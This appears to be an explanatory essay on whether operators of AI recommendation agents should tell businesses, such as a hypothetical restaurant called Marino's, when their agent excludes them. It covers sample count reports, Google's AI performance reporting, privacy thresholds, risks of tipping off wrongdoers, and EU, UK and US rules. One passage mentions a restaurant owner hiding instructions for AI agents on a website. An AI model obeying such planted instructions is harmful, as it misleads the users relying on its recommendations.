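A correction channel reveals nothing by itself, but it may fix an exclusion that nobody has noticed. The family could register their address and opening date, and the agent could check those details whenever it found a damaging report about a Marino's. The operator should accept only facts that documents can confirm, because otherwise the other Marino's could register a claim that it had never discriminated against anyone.

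### A monthly report for Marino's

Periodic counts are the only one of the five that could show any trace of a model's tendency. A report for the family might look like this, with invented figures:

| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant requests | 3,900 | 4,000 |
| Times considered | 1,180 | 1,200 |
| Times named | 354 | 300 |
| Times removed by a stated rule | 0 | 48 |
| Source relied on for removals | None | Newspaper report about a restaurant called Marino's (with link) |

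A relevant request is one that Marino's could have met, such as a request for Italian food nearby on a day it is open. The operator should fix this definition in advance, because counting every restaurant request in the city would make the restaurant's share look tiny. The agent considered Marino's if the name was among the candidates it gathered before filtering and ranking. A stated rule can come from the operator or from a user.

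The agent recommended Marino's in 30% of the conversations in which it considered the restaurant in October, and in 25% of them in November. At October's rate, it would have recommended Marino's 360 times in November, 60 more than it did. The 48 removals explain only about 14 of those 60, because the agent would have recommended the restaurant in about 30% of the conversations it was removed from. The other 46 have no recorded cause.

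The figures might reflect a tendency of the model, a new competitor or an update to the agent. If the conversations are independent, chance alone would produce an unexplained gap of this size about 3% of the time. If 10,000 restaurants received such reports, about 300 would see a gap like this each month by chance, so the family should probably wait for December's figures before complaining.

An extra line could help the family narrow down the cause. Suppose the agent opened the old newspaper report in 400 of the 1,152 conversations in which no rule removed Marino's. It named the restaurant in 80 of those 400 (20%) and in 220 of the other 752 (29%). The family would then know which report to respond to, though the difference wouldn't prove that the report was responsible, since requests for somewhere welcoming may lead the agent both to look for such reports and to prefer other restaurants.

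Even with these gaps, the family would learn far more from the report than from questioning the agent or studying their sales.

The operator couldn't always report a "times considered" figure. An agent that answers from memory may never list candidates, in which case the operator could report only the number of requests and how often the agent named Marino's. If the agent searches for "top-rated Italian restaurants" and Marino's doesn't come up, the report can show that the agent didn't consider it, but not why.

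### What operators report now

The closest existing equivalent is a report in Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners. Since June 2026, it has counted how often a site appears in Google's AI search features, at first for some sites only. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, Google has now added clicks and is introducing impression share, the percentage of AI answers to a group of similar searches that include at least one link to the site. The Polish trade report *Google pokazuje w Search Console kliknięcia z odpowiedzi AI w wyszukiwarce* (2026) dates the change to 1 December.

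The Search Console report covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but not the Gemini app. It combines the figures for the two features and gives no ranking positions, according to International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

For Marino's, this comes closest to the "times named" line, but Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* defines an impression as a user seeing a link to the site. If AI Mode recommends Marino's and links only to its Yelp page, the restaurant's report doesn't count the recommendation. The report also has no line for times considered, removals or the source of an accusation.

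Impression share would also hide the fall in the example. It is a share of all the AI answers in a group, including those for which the agent never considered Marino's. Even if every recommendation linked to the restaurant's site, the share would fall only from about 9% in October (354 of 3,900) to 7.5% in November (300 of 4,000). Google shows the share only in bands of 20 percentage points, so both months would appear as "0–20%". A small fall from 21% to 19%, however, would appear as a change of band and might worry the family needlessly.

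Click counts are even less useful for this purpose. Google claims in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* that half of the sites appearing daily in AI features get a higher click-through rate there than from search overall. But an independent check of ten sites, mentioned in International Business Times, found an average rate of 2.7% in AI features, compared with 7.1% in ordinary web search. At 2.7%, a fall from 354 appearances to 300 would reduce clicks from about ten to about eight.

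A UK rule probably prompted the new figures. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had given Google until 3 December to provide clicks and click-through rates, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable points out that the rule covers only the UK, but Google released the data worldwide. Only UK users' clicks carry a new label in the web address, which a site can use to tell visits from Google's AI features apart from other Google visits in its own records.

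Microsoft also has an AI performance report in Bing Webmaster Tools, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console AI Performance Report & AI Blocking Controls* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity are not publicly known to offer a comparable report to businesses in general. No operator is publicly known to tell businesses when its agent leaves them out because of an accusation.

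### How a minimum count protects customers

Google doesn't show site owners the individual questions behind their AI appearances. It says many are unique, so showing them would breach its privacy standards. It groups similar questions instead, and gives an impression share only for groups in which the site has appeared more than 100 times.

If the family could read individual requests, they might recognize a neighbour who had rejected them. But they couldn't pick out the neighbour's request from a monthly total covering at least 100 people.

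The operator should count users, not requests. Otherwise the owner could send 99 requests from one account, wait for someone else to send the hundredth, and subtract their own. Reports for overlapping periods also allow subtraction. If the report for 1–29 November shows 100 removals and the report for 1–30 November shows 101, the difference is one person's request on the last day. Fixed monthly periods and rounding to the nearest ten would prevent most such subtraction.

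A strict minimum would also hide the most useful line in the sample report, which shows that the agent removed Marino's 48 times in November. If the operator printed "fewer than 100" for every smaller number, the family would see the same words for November as for October, when there were no removals.

One solution is for the operator to link to the newspaper report without giving the number of removals, because the link doesn't identify any customers. It could include the link from the next monthly report onwards, so that the date wouldn't point to a particular customer. The family would still learn that their restaurant had an accusation to answer, which matters more than knowing whether it had lost them 48 conversations or 60.

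Minimum counts leave the smallest firms uninformed. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026) notes that sites without enough AI impressions may see no report. A village café with 20 relevant users a month would need five months to reach a minimum of 100, and by then the figures would cover several seasons. A sample of 100 answers would still be far too small to detect a fall from 30% to 25%. Adding random noise to the counts wouldn't solve this, because an error of ten either way would make a count of six meaningless, even though it would hardly affect a count of 300.

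Google's minimum applies to appearances, so if AI Mode never links to Marino's, the family gets no report. They can't tell whether the agent excludes them in thousands of conversations or nobody asks for a restaurant in their area. Google could fix this by basing the minimum on the number of users who made relevant requests. Marino's would then get a report showing 4,000 requests and no recommendations, which would at least give the family a reason to ask questions.

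For the village café, an operator could combine the figures for all the small restaurants in the valley and send them to the local trade association. The association might notice that the agent neglected the whole valley, but it wouldn't notice that the agent had confused one café with another.

### Whether notice helps wrongdoers

Operators have a plausible reason to keep quiet. If the owner of the other Marino's learns why agents avoid it, he or she might change its name, buy friendly reviews or publish pages that push the old report down the search results. The owner might also hide instructions for AI agents on the restaurant's website. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a European Commission proposal, notes that the proposed ban on manipulative website design doesn't mention merchants who manipulate an agent in this way.

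Google was dealing with cheats long before AI agents existed. When its staff find that a website breaks its spam rules, they can lower the site's ranking or remove it from search results, which Google calls a manual action. Google then tells the owner the type of violation through Search Console, and the owner can fix the problem and ask for reconsideration. Google's automatic systems also demote sites, but the owners normally get no individual message and have to guess from a fall in traffic.

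Google therefore tells some suspected cheats that it has caught them, even though spammers have a strong incentive to learn from the message. It mainly withholds how it detects them. When the CMA drew up rules on fair ranking, Google argued that it should not have to disclose the indirect signals behind its ranking scores or anything that could help people manipulate results. In its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA agreed that notices of ranking changes could leave out information that would enable manipulation.

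But both sides accepted that Google can announce a rule before enforcing it. Google had given two months' warning of a policy against back-button hijacking, in which a site interferes with the browser's back button. A site that stops doing this before the deadline avoids the penalty, but it also stops trapping visitors. Similarly, if the other Marino's learned that agents avoid restaurants that discriminate and began to treat all customers equally, few people would call that evasion.

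The operators' argument is stronger for restaurants than for websites in one respect, because a restaurant's reform is harder to verify. Google can revisit a website and check that the spam has gone, but an AI operator can't see how staff treat people at the door, so an owner who promises to reform might change only what appears online. Before ending the exclusion, the operator could ask for evidence from others, such as a settlement with the customers who complained.

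How much a notice helps a dishonest owner also depends on the evidence it discloses. The case against the other Marino's rests on a newspaper report, which the restaurant's owner can't edit and probably already knows about, so linking to it reveals little. If an agent judged restaurants by certain phrases in their reviews, publishing the phrases would help a dishonest owner write reviews without them. The operator could show the owner the reviews and the accusation without revealing how it scores reviews.

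Yelp goes further and shows the accusation to everyone. In October 2020 it introduced an alert for businesses accused of racist behaviour, with a link to a news article. It reserved this alert for strong evidence of egregious conduct, such as an employee using a racist slur, and used a milder alert about public attention when the evidence was weaker. Yelp said it had placed more than 450 alerts connected with the Black Lives Matter movement between late May and the end of September that year, on the pages of businesses accused of racist behaviour or targeted by it.

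A public alert warns a dishonest owner as much as a private notice would, and Yelp evidently thinks customers' need to know outweighs this risk. Yelp's and Google's practice shows that notifying businesses is workable, but we can't conclude from it that notice is harmless, because neither company has published a test of how often notified businesses go on to hide their conduct.

In the earlier example, a flag marked 90 businesses that discriminate and 495 that don't. Suppose the operator notifies all 585, half of the innocent ones clear themselves (about 248), and a fifth of the guilty ones use the notice to escape the flag (18). On these rough numbers, notice does more good than harm unless each discriminator that escapes does more harm than about 14 wrongful exclusions.

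The result changes if the flag is much more accurate. If it marked only 0.1% of innocent businesses instead of 5%, it would wrongly flag about ten. Sending notices would clear five of those but let 18 discriminators escape, so silence would be easier to defend. The shares are invented, but they suggest that operators with the least accurate flags have the most reason to send notices. An operator that wants to withhold notices to prevent evasion should therefore first show that its flags are accurate.

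### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main rules in the EU, the UK or the US clearly entitles Marino's to hear that an AI agent has excluded it:

| Rule | Status | AI agents covered | Businesses without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | In force, repeal proposed | Perhaps, if they count as search engines | Covered by the search-engine rules |
| EU Digital Services Act, statement of reasons | In force | Only when they act as hosting services | Covered only if they use the service |
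| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Those that can conclude contracts | No duty to notify them |
| UK fair-ranking requirement | Applies from 17 December 2026 | Google's AI search features | Covered if they publish on the web |
| US adverse-action notices | In force | No specific rule | Covers decisions such as credit, not recommendations |

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires an online marketplace or booking service to give a business reasons for suspending it, but only if the two have a contract. If a booking service dropped Marino's from its listings, the family could rely on this rule, but they couldn't use it against an agent operator they had never dealt with.

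The rules for search engines don't depend on a contract. A search engine must publish the main factors that determine ranking, but need not reveal details that would let businesses manipulate the results. If it removes a website or changes its rank because a third party complained, the website's owner can ask to read the complaint. That could help Marino's if someone had sent the operator the old newspaper report. But the rule wouldn't apply if the agent found the report itself, and it is unclear whether a chat assistant that searches the web counts as a search engine.

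*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal most of this regulation, arguing that the Digital Services Act had made much of it redundant. As of October 2026, the proposal had not reached the final negotiations between the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so the regulation still applies. Some governments doubt that general transparency rules help businesses much. The Danish authorities, in a note to the OECD titled *Regulating ranking in digital markets* (2026), call the benefit of such rules uncertain and add that AI-driven search complicates them further.

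The Digital Services Act contains the EU's nearest equivalent to the notice Marino's would want. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information that their users provide, to give a statement of reasons when they remove or demote that information because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, whether the service used automation and how to appeal. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, so EU law already makes an exception for some suspected cheats.

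Article 17 of the Digital Services Act protects people who use a hosting service. If a review site demoted the page that Marino's had set up there, the family could expect a statement of reasons. But a restaurant that an agent finds on the open web has given the agent's operator nothing to host, and the agent hasn't removed anything the restaurant posted. The right to read a third party's complaint could disappear with the older regulation, and the Digital Services Act doesn't clearly replace it for such a restaurant.

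The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, covers AI agents directly. William Fry explains that Article 26 applies to software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, including entering into contracts. Users would choose whether to confirm every purchase, some or none. If an agent's provider was paid for suggesting a merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the user to confirm, whatever setting the user had chosen.

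These duties protect the consumer, so an agent could follow all of them and still silently drop Marino's. An assistant that only suggests restaurants may not fall under Article 26 at all. William Fry describes the proposal as treating the agent's act as the consumer's own, which fits the view that an agent answers only to its user. In August 2026 a US appeals court reasoned similarly when it lifted an injunction Amazon had obtained against Perplexity's shopping agent. It held that, under the US computer-fraud statute, the user who directed the agent was the person accessing Amazon's systems.

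The proposal would keep competitors' existing right to sue over unfair commercial practices, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Marino's might be able to sue a rival restaurant that spread the false story, but an operator is not normally a restaurant's competitor. The proposal also won't help anyone soon. Parliament and the governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final text enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

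The UK's new requirement covers businesses that have no contract with Google. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June 2026, takes effect six months later. It requires Google to rank unpaid search results, including those in AI Overviews and AI Mode, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It protects any "publisher", meaning anyone who makes content available on the web, so a UK restaurant with a website qualifies.

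The requirement applies only to Google's search service. The CMA expects it to cover AI agents that Google builds into search, but not rival agents such as ChatGPT or Claude. The CMA left the Gemini assistant out when it designated Google's search business for regulation in October 2025.

Google must also give publishers 30 business days' notice of ranking changes they can respond to, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. Publishers can ask Google to reconsider a manual action, and the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* set an expected deadline of 14 business days for a substantive reply. Publishers that Google has manually excluded from its search index must have a way to settle the dispute outside court.

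Several businesses asked the CMA to extend the complaints process to decisions that Google's algorithms make. The final version limits individual reconsideration to manual actions. Publishers can give feedback on the market effects of a significant ranking change, but not if their only complaint is that they now rank below someone else. Google has to pass the feedback to the CMA if at least 50 publishers respond within 30 business days. If AI Mode confused one restaurant with another without any employee's involvement, the family would have no manual action to challenge. Another 49 publishers would also be unlikely to complain about the same mistake.

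Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that turns someone down for credit, insurance or a job because of a consumer report must give them an adverse-action notice naming the agency that supplied the report. They can then get a copy of the report and dispute errors. The law defines a consumer as an individual, so a restaurant company doesn't have these rights. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives businesses some notice rights, but only when they apply for credit.

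Under the credit-reporting rules, a notice can disclose the source of damaging information without revealing how the decision-maker scored it. Those rules don't cover Marino's, because it has not applied to the agent for anything and leaving a restaurant out of an answer is not a decision about credit, insurance or employment. But an operator could voluntarily do something similar by sending Marino's the newspaper report and an address for corrections.
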